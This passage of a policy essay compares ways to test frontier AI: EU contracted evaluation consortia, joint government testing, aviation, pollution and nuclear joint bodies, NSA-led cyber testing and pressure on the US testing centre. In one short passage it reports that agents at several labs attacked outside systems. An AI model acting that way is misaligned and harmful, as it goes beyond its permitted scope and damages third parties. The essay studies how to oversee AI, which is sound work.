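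The European Commission mentions no qualified alert in its account of the panel's meeting on November 23. One would have added little, because the incidents were already public and the Commission could demand information on its own authority. An alert would matter more if the experts noticed a danger that the AI Office had missed or preferred not to pursue. At the meeting, they were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk and several other subjects.

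### Buying tests from consortia

The panel can advise on methods, but the AI Office buys most of its outside testing work through contracts. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value of its main tender at €9.08 million, which the office divided into six lots. Five of these cover particular dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
- cyber attacks
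- loss of control over AI systems
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI

The sixth lot covers software, cloud support and methods for testing agents. The lots average about €1.5 million each.

For each danger, the contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm might happen and what level of risk should cause concern. It then builds new tests and fits existing public ones into the same framework. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice also calls for a standard procedure for assessing risk, regular briefings on new developments, and red-teaming and uplift studies when the office needs them.

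The Commission is to keep the new tests private. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions, as with CAISI's unpublished benchmarks. But outside scientists can't easily find mistakes in private tests, so the AI Office needs enough expertise to check the tests it has bought itself.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) also lists GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The work lasts three years and includes assessments of frontier models. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

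The group that won the sociotechnical lot includes the consultancy Technopolis Group, the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, two other organisations, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Their project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028 and covers evaluations and a "technical compliance toolkit". Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, the EU's guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models.

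These are consortia in a narrower sense than NIST's. Each has a handful of members, a contract, a budget and a list of deliverables, so the AI Office can hold someone responsible if a test is late or bad. The office also chose members for the task, whereas NIST admits qualified applicants first come, first served. So far the winners have announced plans but no results, which is not surprising this early in a three-year contract.

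The same specialists turn up in several places. SecureBio (2026) described the EU work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. That experience should help the AI Office, but two governments using the same specialists may share blind spots. Roles also overlap within the EU system, where Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, sits on the scientific panel. The rules allow this, since testing models does not by itself get FAR.AI barred as a model provider. The Commission has to consider possible conflicts when it assigns panel work, and asking Gleave to review FAR.AI's own tests would be an obvious one.

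### When a developer must bring in an evaluator

The EU also expects developers to arrange outside evaluations themselves. Developers can sign its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to doing their own tests.

A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. A developer that could not appoint an evaluator has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risk.

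The second exception closely resembles one that Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, proposed during the drafting. They wanted outside assessment to be the default, with an exemption if a four-week search found nobody qualified. They argued mainly that evaluators have so much discretion over how to test a model that a developer testing its own model can bias the result. Industry representatives opposed making outside assessment mandatory.

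The exception is sensible while good evaluators are scarce, because a rushed test by an unqualified firm could give false comfort. Its weakness is that the developer runs the search and first judges who qualifies. The AI Office could reduce that discretion by setting clear standards, but it was still gathering expert views on them in June 2026, nearly a year after the Code came out. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announced a July workshop on the skills and independence that outside evaluators should have.

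The office already has a possible pool of evaluators. The European Commission says that more than 70 organisations attended the office's first workshop on testing general-purpose models in December 2024, which led to a Network of Evaluators. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission build 'network of evaluators'*, reported that the network might supply a shortlist of qualified reviewers for both developers and the Commission. The office would first need a way to vet those listed, since attending a workshop does not prove competence.

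### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments can also borrow expertise from one another. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, published its third joint exercise in July 2025. One part tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other tested them for cybersecurity dangers. Members pooled their technical and language skills, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests.

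The most useful lesson was that small changes in the design of an evaluation can significantly affect its results, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports. An agent may do better, for example, if evaluators give it more attempts or different tools. Two institutes could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake or favouring the developer.

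This complicates back-checks. If an outside evaluator gives a model a lower danger score than government staff do, the cause could be a conflict of interest or a difference in settings. The second team has to reproduce the original settings before it can tell which is more likely. It should then vary them, because a result that holds only under one set of tools and prompts is a poor basis for a decision.

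### Which work stays with government staff

The British and European arrangements differ most in how much of the testing itself the government buys from outside:

| Task | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | Institute staff | Office staff, with advice from the panel |
| Writing specialist tests | Institute staff, contractors and universities | Mostly contracted consortia |
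| Running tests | Mostly institute staff | Office staff, contractors or experts whom the Commission appoints |
| Getting access to a closed model | Agreement with the developer | Legal power to request access |
| Acting on a bad result | The developer decides, with the institute's advice | The Commission can require changes or restrict the model |

Both governments keep the final judgement and give outside experts work that needs rare knowledge, such as writing questions about pathogens. UK AISI can keep most of the testing in-house because it has a large technical staff. The AI Office buys red-teaming and uplift studies on demand, which lets it cover more subjects than 36 people could cover alone.

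Contractors' errors could have greater consequences in the EU than in Britain. If a contractor to UK AISI overstates a danger, the institute may give a developer bad advice, which the developer can reject. In the EU, the same mistake could contribute to an order restricting a model, and an understated danger could lead the Commission to leave a dangerous model on the market. The AI Office therefore has more need than UK AISI to repeat some of its contractors' work, but it has fewer people to do it.

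## The case for a consortium of experts and companies

Some people conclude from these staff shortages that agencies should work with universities and developers in a standing joint body instead of trying to match their expertise. The NIST AI Consortium has produced too little to show whether they are right. Aviation, air pollution research and nuclear power offer better evidence because they have had joint bodies for decades.

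### The argument for pooled expertise

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety, says that developers' "internal teams possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". Developers also have data that outsiders can't collect, such as records of how customers misuse a model. Many of the relevant biologists, chemists and security researchers work at universities. When NIST gathered its consortium in 2024, it described the members as "on the frontlines of creating and using the most advanced AI systems".

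Supporters add that testing methods change faster than an agency can hire. A benchmark may be useless within a year because every new model gets nearly full marks. The American testing centre lost two directors in 2026, one within days of being hired, and ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head. A university or company that already employs the right people can lend them to a project much sooner than a government can recruit them.

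Companies are also more likely to follow standards that they helped to write, because they know the standards are workable and can't easily complain about them afterwards. Robert Matthews, a safety analyst at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described this kind of commitment in AeroSafety World (2007). Members of aviation's joint safety team sent senior officials who could commit their organisations to specific actions, and the team expected every member to support what it had agreed.

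Almost everyone agrees that developers know the most about their own models. It is less clear whether they will share embarrassing information or act on conclusions that cost them money.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission responded by setting a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. The airlines' trade association, Boeing and the largest pilots' union had already started their own safety group in January 1997. The group worked without the government at first and published a list of priorities that December, according to Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*. In 1998 the group and the government merged their efforts into the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), with one chair from each side.

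CAST's members have included Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline associations, NASA, the Defense Department and the FAA. Unions for pilots and air traffic controllers also take part. Members join voluntarily and speak in confidence, and nobody may pass on sensitive data without its owner's consent.

The team's first study examined crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Analysts traced the chain of events in ten well-documented accidents, listed 106 measures that might have broken the chain, and scored each measure for effectiveness. A separate group then considered whether each was technically feasible, affordable, quick enough, acceptable to the public, and possible without a lengthy regulatory process. This work led to eight safety projects, each with a plan setting out who would do what, by when and at what cost.

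A permanent data group later compared projects across all kinds of accident. It gave each past accident a severity score and estimated how far each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. In simplified form, the share of risk that the whole programme removes is

R = Σ sᵢeᵢ / Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the severity of accident i and eᵢ is the estimated chance that the projects would have prevented it. By this method CAST credited itself with removing 73% of the fatality risk by 2007. That figure is a forecast from old accidents and expert judgement, and some of the experts had designed the projects. It is useful for choosing between projects but weak as proof that they worked.

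As accidents became rarer, the team turned to reports of near misses and data from ordinary flights. A shared database, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), now gathers these from airlines that account for 99% of American airline operations. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives an example of how CAST uses the data. Cockpit alarms that warn of nearby terrain had nearly eliminated one type of crash, but pilots were reporting false alarms and starting to ignore them. Analysts worked out what caused the false alarms, CAST adopted two remedies, and reports of false alarms fell. No single airline would have had enough data to see the pattern as clearly.

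### How much of the fall in risk was CAST's doing

According to the FAA, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. *Reducing health care hazards* (Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues, 2009) credited CAST with the improvement and proposed copying it in medicine. The FAA more cautiously attributes the fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

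Flying was also getting safer long before CAST existed. The Flight Safety Foundation gives these worldwide figures for a passenger's risk of death:

| Period | Risk of death | Fall from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | – |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 53% |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 42% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 52% |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 66% |

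The risk has roughly halved every ten years for five decades (Werfelman, 2024). If American airlines had only kept pace with that trend, their risk would have fallen by about 50% in CAST's first decade. It fell by 83%, leaving 17% of the starting risk, about a third of what the trend alone would have left.

CAST didn't cause all of that difference. The industry founded it after an unusually bad run of accidents, so the rate would probably have improved somewhat anyway. New aircraft and new rules helped too. But China and other countries adopted many of CAST's measures, so some of the worldwide improvement may also be due to CAST. It probably deserves a good deal of the credit, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other causes.

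CAST also had an easier job than an AI consortium would have, because preventing accidents saved money. The team estimated that its programme cost $540 million over 13 years and that having fewer accidents saved more than $670 million a year. Airlines bear much of the cost of a crash. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm.

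### When pooled data did not prevent an accident

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Afterward, ASIAS analysts searched one set of pilots' reports and found 85 about close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. The figure comes from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony by the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates accidents. Other data showed helicopters on two nearby routes passing within 500 feet of airplanes more than five times a month.

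The NTSB mainly blamed the FAA, which had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to act on warnings. But the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* also lists a lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) adds that the organisations involved had limited awareness of the data. Helicopter operators did not know when their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision alarm.

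The country with probably the best pooled safety data in any industry still missed a danger that people had reported for years. Confidentiality encourages people to report, but it also limits who can notice a pattern. In 2021, for example, the FAA's own inspectors still couldn't see the national trends in ASIAS. An AI consortium that collected incident reports would need someone with the duty to search them and the authority to act on them.

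The collision also involved two parts of aviation that had separate safety teams, one for airlines and one for helicopter operators. Commercial UAV News reports that in March 2026 officials announced that a single U.S. Aviation Safety Team would coordinate the work of these and other groups.

### The Health Effects Institute

Unlike CAST, whose members study their own industry, the Health Effects Institute (HEI), founded in 1980, pays outside researchers to study how air pollution affects health. It receives roughly half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from makers of vehicles and engines.

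Neither the EPA nor industry runs the Health Effects Institute (HEI), and its directors come from outside both. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. One committee of scientists chooses the studies, and a different committee reviews the results and publishes a commentary on each. HEI publishes findings whether or not its sponsors like them, and it takes no position on what the law should be. Sponsors do have some influence over the questions it studies. According to HEI's *New Report on Air Quality Trends*, the institute consulted its sponsors at the EPA and in industry on its strategic plan, along with scientists and environmental groups.

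The hardest test of this arrangement was the dispute over the Harvard Six Cities study, which followed more than 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1997 the EPA based new limits on fine particles partly on this result, according to Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel*. Industry groups attacked the study and demanded the raw data, but Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* reports that when Douglas Dockery, one of the researchers, went to Washington that year, he met protesters in white lab coats with signs reading "Harvard, release the data!"

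Harvard then let a team chosen by the Health Effects Institute (HEI) examine the data in confidence. The statistician Daniel Krewski led the team, and HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) presents its work in two parts. The team first compared a sample of the data with the original records and tried to reproduce the published numbers. In about 250 death records, it found two wrong dates and two wrong causes of death. Errors were more common in the answers about dust and fumes at work, affecting about 6% of the questionnaires for each.

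In the second part, Krewski's team reran the analysis with other statistical models and tested other possible explanations for the deaths. The main finding held, although pollution seemed to do more harm to people with less education. The team also reanalysed the larger American Cancer Society study and found that deaths were linked to sulphur dioxide as well as to fine particles. According to Inside Climate News, the outcome affirmed findings that groups allied with the fossil fuel and tobacco industries had tried to discredit.

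Vehicle makers provided half the funding for an institute that confirmed evidence for stricter rules on pollution, including pollution from vehicles. This is good evidence that industry money need not decide a result. The balance of funding probably helped, because any answer was likely to displease one of the sponsors. An institute funded only by AI developers would not have that protection.

HEI's approach could suit a dispute over whether a biology benchmark measures the ability to make a weapon. A trusted team could examine confidential test questions and company data, then publish its conclusions without revealing the questions. The process would be too slow for most decisions about a particular model. Krewski's report came out three years after the EPA had set its limits, and an AI model can be obsolete within a year.

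### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 resulted partly from a failure to share information. A valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, as one later did at Three Mile Island, and the operators at both plants misread the problem in much the same way. The lesson from Ohio never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission told the industry it must "set and police its own standards of excellence", and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

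INPO goes further than CAST or HEI because it judges individual members. About every two years, a team of its staff and experienced people from other utilities spends around two weeks at a plant, watching operators work and checking maintenance and training. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, which embarrasses those with the worst ratings. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

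The public doesn't see the ratings or the reports. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can read the evaluations, but INPO has fought wider release. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. INPO argues that plant staff would be less frank with evaluators if their mistakes might appear in the newspapers. That is plausible, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is too lenient with anyone.

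American plants have improved greatly since then. They produced about 65% of their maximum possible output in 1978, 56% in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. But output measures reliability more than safety, and it stayed below 60% until 1988, more than eight years after INPO began work. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and from the late 1990s deregulation gave many owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. As with CAST, the joint body's share of the improvement is unknown.

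INPO's influence could depend heavily on the regulator. At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from other utilities worked much better once the government had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the owner's two most senior executives left in 1988.

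### The regulator alongside

None of these bodies approves a product. CAST doesn't certify aircraft; the FAA does, partly through manufacturers' own employees. HEI doesn't set pollution limits, and INPO doesn't license reactors. The regulator can still say no if one of these bodies becomes too friendly with its members.

Regulators also put pressure on companies to take part in these voluntary programs. Airlines adopt CAST's measures by choice, but FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and may watch it more closely if it hasn't. The FAA can also ground an airline that refuses to follow the law. A utility that ignored INPO would eventually have to explain itself to the NRC. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling, to supplement government oversight and not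 replace it.

An AI consortium in the United States would work without a regulator that can block a release or order a repair, because CAISI has neither power. The EU comes closer to having such a regulator, since the AI Office can restrict a model. A joint body that includes developers would therefore be less risky in the EU than in the United States.

### The September 2026 pact

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls", work with an outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed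 accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies also promised to try to keep their AI tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and talked of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. In November, ABC News reported that his administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. Some of the accord's steps might later become law, according to its text. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

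These promises are useful, but they don't create a joint body like the other three. Each company has its own controls, its own auditor and its own board committee. The published terms don't require companies to pool incident data, inspect one another or show their results to competitors. If an auditor finds a serious weakness at one developer, the others may never learn of it, which is the problem INPO's founders set out to solve. The accord also gives universities no role.

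The White House discussed its unpublished testing framework with companies before the pact. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) describes an August meeting with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Private talks leave scientists outside the companies with no way to point out that a rule is too weak, though such talks may well produce rules that companies will follow.

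### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to their own industry body. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which is a start on the kind of exchange that aviation has.

Its report on outside evaluators is more useful than critics of industry might expect, and could help anyone designing a back-check. It distinguishes between repeating a developer's test, reviewing whether the test measures the right thing, and trying a different method. It acknowledges that repeating a test often reveals mistakes, such as staff running the original incorrectly or scoring that favours some answers.

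But the Forum leaves the important choices to its members. Developers bring in outsiders "where appropriate", and the Forum presents its report as an account of current and emerging practice, not a set of standards. It says outside assessments "complement" internal ones but do not replace them. INPO's members gave it the right to inspect and rank all of them. The Forum has announced no such powers, and without them a careless developer has little to fear from the others.

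Cooperation was also easier for nuclear utilities. In INPO's early years most of them had a local monopoly, so a utility lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor. AI developers compete directly, and a delay at one is an opportunity for the rest. But they share an interest in avoiding a disaster, since the public may not distinguish between them afterwards. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. The record of voluntary sharing is too short to show whether that shared interest outweighs the competition.

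### Whether industry would be writing its own tests

The most serious objection to a consortium is that it lets companies write the tests they will have to pass. CAST's history gives this objection some support. Industry wrote its safety priorities before the government joined, and the FAA's later list closely matched them. Bozin, who worked for the airlines' trade association, said the similarity was no coincidence.

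The priorities seem to have been good, because both lists began with what had killed people in past accidents. Evidence from crashes limits how far an aircraft company can argue that a danger doesn't matter. AI has fewer accidents to learn from, and the worst ones people fear have not happened. An AI committee has to decide in advance which dangers to test for and how much risk is too much, so its members' interests can influence its decisions more.

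Industry influence is also hard to spot because it mostly affects what gets left out. CAST dropped measures that cost too much for the safety they offered, and one of its criteria favoured measures that needed no long regulatory process. Both are sensible ways to get results quickly, but they mean that someone else has to propose an expensive measure that needs a new rule. In aviation, the NTSB often does this. For years it pressed for cockpit equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft. The FAA declined to require more in November 2024, two months before the Washington collision. The NTSB later calculated that such equipment could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact, instead of about 20.

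Developers in a consortium can help decide what a good biology test should measure and how to score it. They shouldn't see the final questions, because AI test questions are much less useful once developers have seen them. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) doesn't have this problem, since airlines gain no improper advantage from knowing how it analyses accidents.

Companies should not set the pass mark either. Their scientists are well placed to explain why a test is confusing or gives unstable results, and ignoring them would make the tests worse. But they have no special authority on how much danger the public should accept, and they have an obvious stake in the answer. The agency can decide that itself and publish its reasons. It can also let members publish their dissent, which NIST's publicity rule for its consortium currently discourages.

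Such a body would do better to start by studying incidents than by setting pass marks. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI have all had agents that attacked outside systems. A joint team could set out the chain of events in each case, as CAST did with its first ten crashes, and work out which safeguards would have stopped the attacks. The companies have the logs, and people at universities could help read them. A regulator would still have to make sure that the companies handed over logs that could embarrass them.

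## The case for testing by government staff and public laboratories

In a joint body such as CAST, members discuss dangers in front of their competitors. Some AI tests don't suit that setting, because they can produce working methods of attack or delay a developer's launch. Supporters of public testing want government staff or government-sponsored laboratories to do these tests.

### What public testers offer

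Government evaluators have no commercial stake in the result, unlike a testing firm that depends on repeat business. They can also use classified information, which includes much of what is known about how foreign states break into power grids and why past weapons programmes failed. An evaluator with a security clearance can check whether a model gets past the step that real attackers find hardest, which a private tester without a clearance may leave out of an otherwise plausible test.

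Public testers also answer to elected bodies. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars with dummies inside, share the results with the public and set national standards. If such an agency does poor work, Congress can question its officials and change its budget, whereas a private tester answers mainly to its client.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) also argues that direct access lets regulators learn things companies may not tell them. Companies have the closest view of their own products but don't always share what they learn, as with oil companies' research on climate change. In several industries, regulators with continuous access learned enough to write standard procedures, and private auditors could later take over some of the work. On this view, a government should do the early testing itself, even if it plans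 to hand over much of the work later.

### Criteria from other high-risk industries

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, using "audit" broadly enough to include AI evaluations. Eight were American, covering aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, among others. The ninth was the EU's system for large online platforms. Governments did more of the work themselves where an audit was more *critical*, which depended on four things:

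- how much harm the product could do to outsiders
- how uncertain the risks were
- how costly it was to verify the company's claims
- how sensitive the information was that auditors had to see

Governments also did more in industries with only a few large firms, where there are fewer audits to do. The usual measure of this concentration is the Herfindahl index,

H = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is firm i's market share in per cent. For AI, Stein and colleagues assumed two firms with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each. That gives an index of 1,875, compared with 1,500 for nuclear power.

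They turned these patterns into a three-step procedure. The first step is to ask whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do it. The second is to ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. The third is to choose the auditor that best fits both answers. A government can apply the steps separately to developing a test, collecting the evidence and judging it.

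The procedure is useful for sorting tests, but the evidence behind it is limited. Stein and colleagues described who does the auditing but did not measure whether it works. Some of their measures are also crude, such as judging uncertainty partly by the length of an industry's technical standards. They classed aviation as having heavy public involvement at every stage, although aircraft makers' own engineers approve parts of the design for the FAA.

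The result for AI also depends on what one already believes about its dangers. On a scale from 1 to 3, AI's average score across all the factors ranged from 1.7, just above finance (1.5), to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity (2.66). Someone who expects little harm from AI could use the same procedure to argue for private testing.

### A test for attacks on the power grid

Suppose the government wants to test whether a developer's unreleased model could help someone break into an electricity company's control systems. The table compares this test with a routine audit of whether the developer follows its own safety procedures.

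| Criterion | Test for attacks on the grid | Audit of safety procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | High: an attack could cut off people who have never used the model | Lower: a missed fault does harm only if something else also fails |
| Uncertainty | High: new models bring new skills, and there are few past attacks to learn from | Low: auditors have checked company procedures for decades |
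| Cost of verifying claims | High: it takes a realistic copy of the control system, security engineers and long runs | Moderate: it takes mainly documents and interviews |
| Sensitive information | High: the result may be a working method of attack | Usually limited to business secrets |

The test for attacks is clearly critical, so the first step favours a public body or its appointee. The second step also favours the government, with some reservations. Few companies build models this capable, so a public body could keep up with the tests. But it would need people who understand both hacking and power systems. Stein and colleagues estimate that assessing a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors.

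At the third step, government staff and specialists with clearances would run the model and judge the result. The developer could still help design the test and set up the model. Stein and colleagues even suggest a joint team that includes the developer's senior staff. Such a team should keep the developer out of the final judgement, or it would lose much of the independence that justified a public tester.

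A private auditor under public oversight could audit safety procedures. Stein and colleagues would also consider private firms for standard benchmarks that need only ordinary customer access. Their case for public testing therefore covers only the most dangerous and secret work.

Even this would take a large staff. Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of people, far more than CAISSI can afford on $10 million a year. They scaled staff numbers in other industries to the American AI industry, which they valued at $25 billion in 2024. This gave 600 to 900 people based on aviation, 100 to 200 based on medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The range is so wide that "hundreds" is only a rough guess.

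### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the Trump administration gave cyber testing to public bodies, much as these criteria would suggest. The order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces in full, gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA). This is the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The process has four parts:

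1. Agencies including the NSA create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
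4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen their defences before the model spreads.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the government may see it well over a month before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, and developers don't have to take part. The order also states that the section does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

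The order covers only cyber capabilities, so tests for biological and chemical weapons, where classified knowledge may matter just as much, still depend on the centre's agreements with developers. The order does not name the centre, and it gives NIST's director only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary. However, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes CAISI as having a part in the resulting framework.

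The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. Collecting details of many companies' models in federal systems could attract hackers.

The government may have more leverage than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers would presumably consider that when deciding whether to cooperate.

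### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Hiding the test questions is justified, as with any private benchmark. Attackers might also use a published threshold to identify which models are worth stealing. Hiding the general rules is harder to defend when the largest developers have already read a draft, because the secrecy then mainly affects outside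 scientists and the public.

Three people familiar with the framework told POLITICO that it exempts open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). These models had been less capable than the best American ones, and the government can download and test them after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so if one crosses the threshold, an early test would be worth more than for a closed model, which the developer can still withdraw.

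### Federally funded laboratories as assessors

The order lets the NSA's director help write the standard and then decide which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no qualified outsider is in a position to catch the agency's mistakes. She proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which are privately run American laboratories with long-term government sponsorship.

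Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies the order puts in charge. They would assess the models, but officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

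An FFRDC's agreement with its sponsor restricts the work it can do for others, so the laboratory doesn't depend on money from the developers whose models it would test. This is a stronger protection against conflicts of interest than asking a commercial firm to declare its clients.

But the restriction doesn't make an FFRDC independent of the government. All four of Liu's candidates have contracts with the Defense Department, which contains the NSA. An assessor could hesitate to contradict an agency inside the department that sponsors it. Universities that host these laboratories may also have ties to developers. Carnegie Mellon, for example, is a member of NIST's consortium alongside the leading AI companies, so a sponsor would have to check that the laboratory's staff were separate from such projects.

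Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and expense. She thinks the cost is manageable because the laboratories already have contracts, technical staff and secure buildings, but she doesn't estimate the delay. That delay could be a problem within a 30-day window, since UK AISI allowed several weeks for full red-teaming alone. If the NSA finished its tests before an FFRDC began, the second team would often have time for only quick automated tests.

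The two teams could work at the same time, or the FFRDC could repeat only a sample of the NSA's tests. This kind of check would catch many errors in running and scoring the tests, but it would be less likely to find a dangerous ability that the benchmark didn't measure. To find such abilities, the laboratory would need to review the benchmark between launches, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

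### Political pressure on public testers

Political leaders can put pressure on a tester that is part of the government. They may want results that favor American companies, results that reflect badly on Chinese ones, or no results published before an election. In 2026, CAISI had several of the conditions that make such pressure easier.

The centre lost two directors that year, neither of whom had lasted more than a few months. ABC News reported that by November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director. An acting head with another full-time job has less time to defend the centre's findings, and perhaps less standing to do so.

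Its reporting line also moved closer to the president. On October 12, Reuters relayed a report by *The Information*, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change.

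The Associated Press story of November 8, carried by ABC News, gave a slightly different account. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that the White House arrangement was informal and that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report to an office there. The two accounts probably describe the same change at different stages, but no public order sets out who now has authority over the centre's findings.

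Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. That was before the reported plan to move the officials, so the move can't by itself explain why publication stopped. There is also no public evidence that anyone at the White House has changed a finding, but without the reports, outsiders would find it very hard to notice if someone did.

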